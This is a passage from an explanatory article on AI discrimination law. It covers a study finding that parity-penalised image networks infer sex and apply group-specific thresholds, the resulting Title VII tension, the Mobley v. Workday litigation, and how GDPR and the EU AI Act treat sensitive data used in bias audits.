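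One of their proposed remedies is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. In a simple regression, a company can include race during training, so that other variables don't have to stand in for it, and then enter the same value for everyone when it makes decisions. This is less reliable in a deep network, which could ignore the race field and still infer race from the image. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers develop caps on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy. Neither proposal is a general rule of US law.

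### When the remedy sorts people by group

Training a network to be fairer can create a legal problem. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that many networks trained to satisfy demographic parity did so by inferring each person's group and applying different standards to different groups.

They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young", "attractive" and "male". From nine labels they took every combination of one label to predict and another to treat as the protected attribute, 72 in all. For each combination they trained 12 networks with an extra penalty in the loss:

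loss = prediction error + λ · (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)².

A larger λ pushes the network harder towards parity. Training uses the group labels, but the finished network receives only the photograph.

Lohaus and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, the probe tended to recover the attribute more accurately as λ increased, and the trend was significant in 62. When the task was to predict "attractive", the probe's accuracy for sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. This makes sense because the penalty applies only to the scores. A network can equalise average scores by raising them for one group, and to do that it has to tell the groups apart. The team did not expect the result to hold for methods that aim to remove the attribute from the representation.

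To find out whether the networks were using the group, the team built one that did so openly. It had one head, f, for the main task and another, g, that gave about 1 for men and 0 for women. A weighted sum decided the outcome:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂, with a positive decision if F(x) > 0.

Suppose a₁ is 1 and a₂ is −0.4. A man then passes if f is above −0.6, but a woman passes only if f is above 0.4. A man and a woman who both have an f of zero therefore get different decisions because of their sex. Since both heads are weighted sums of the same representation, adding their weights gives a single head that makes the same decisions, with no sex classifier visible in the merged network's design.

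The team chose a₁ and a₂ so that this sum imitated a network trained with the parity penalty. For "attractive", the sum matched that network's decisions about as well as another copy of the network trained from a new random start. They then replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other sex. This swap changed up to 30% of decisions in imitations of the fairest networks, whereas retraining from a new start changed about 7%. With an older method, which relabels borderline training cases until the groups have equal rates, the swap changed up to 35%. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the parity gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed and the result was inconclusive.

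The team made the swap in the imitation rather than the original network. Two networks can make the same decisions on ordinary photographs and still respond differently when someone alters the signal for sex, so editing the original network's activations would have been a more direct test. Still, the rise in the probe's accuracy and the close match in decisions make the team's interpretation likely.

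Under Title VII, an employer could face one claim for using a network with unequal results and another for correcting it. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex, even to help a disadvantaged group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. An employer may do this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

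Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network with the parity penalty can commit disparate treatment just as their openly group-aware version does, because courts accept evidence that an employer systematically treats similar people differently. Their claim that inferring the group is no excuse seems reasonable, but one case they cite for it, *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), is weak support. It concerned location as a proxy for race in drawing a voting district. The Supreme Court only sent the case back for trial, and in 2001 it ruled for the state.

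Their argument also assumes that two people with the same f are similar in the legal sense. If f was learned from records that undervalued women, a woman and a man with equal scores may not be equally qualified, and the correction may only undo that error. They accept this as a possible defence in very narrow circumstances. Among other scholars, Kroll and colleagues considered building fairness measures into the initial design the safest option for a company, while Bent argued that training with racial data and a fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat the races differently. Lohaus and colleagues think the answer depends on the particular system, and call for legislation to permit such corrections. They note that EU law leaves more room for correcting indirect discrimination.

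### US rules and *Mobley v. Workday*

Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, made it US federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department deleted disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII themselves.

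Protection against disparate impact is less secure in credit law. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and other attributes in any aspect of a credit transaction. But the Act's text doesn't mention disparate impact, which lenders knew mainly from the regulations. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from those regulations.

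A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination in health care through tools that support decisions about patients. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Read literally, the duty to identify tools would not cover a chest X-ray network that infers race from pixels, but the general prohibition would.

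The most prominent court case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants allege that a software company's screening tools discriminated against them. In 2024, the federal court in Northern California let disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law because the company has its headquarters in the state. California's employment regulations have covered automated decisions since October 2025 and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one.

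In November 2026, the court in this case was still deciding who could sue together. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined a group claim for age discrimination, which the court provisionally approved in May 2025. The applicants also want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, Workday opposed those classes and asked the court to break up the group claiming age discrimination.

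Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that the three features at issue came from two companies, learned from different data and work differently for each customer. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. The dispute hasn't yet reached what the tools encode, because the applicants must first establish that a tool scored them.

### Sensitive data in Europe

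Data protection law may apply even before a network makes a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include health data and data revealing racial or ethnic origin, but not sex or age.

The Court of Justice has settled that inferences can fall under the prohibition on processing special-category data. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that the prohibition covered publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name indirectly revealed sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company that uses a probe to label people by race is therefore very likely processing special-category data,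 even if the probe is often wrong.

It is less clear whether a network processes sensitive data under the GDPR merely by encoding race in activations that nobody decodes. The activations arguably allow race to be revealed, but so do most photographs, and the GDPR does not treat every photograph as sensitive. The question matters less for X-rays than for résumés and faces, because X-rays are already health data and a hospital needs an exception to process them.

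These rules can also hinder audits that compare outcomes by race. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, originally let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

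The article allows organisations to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, a standard that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January, according to National Law Review. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias and may not let other parties access it, which could make it difficult to bring in an outside auditor. For the newly covered organisations and systems, the article permits bias checks but does not require them. UK law already has an exception that lets organisations process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment.

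The same regulation postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training data for possible biases. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were postponed partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

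A private company's hiring program that is on the market before the December 2027 date will be exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The bans on direct and indirect discrimination already apply to it.
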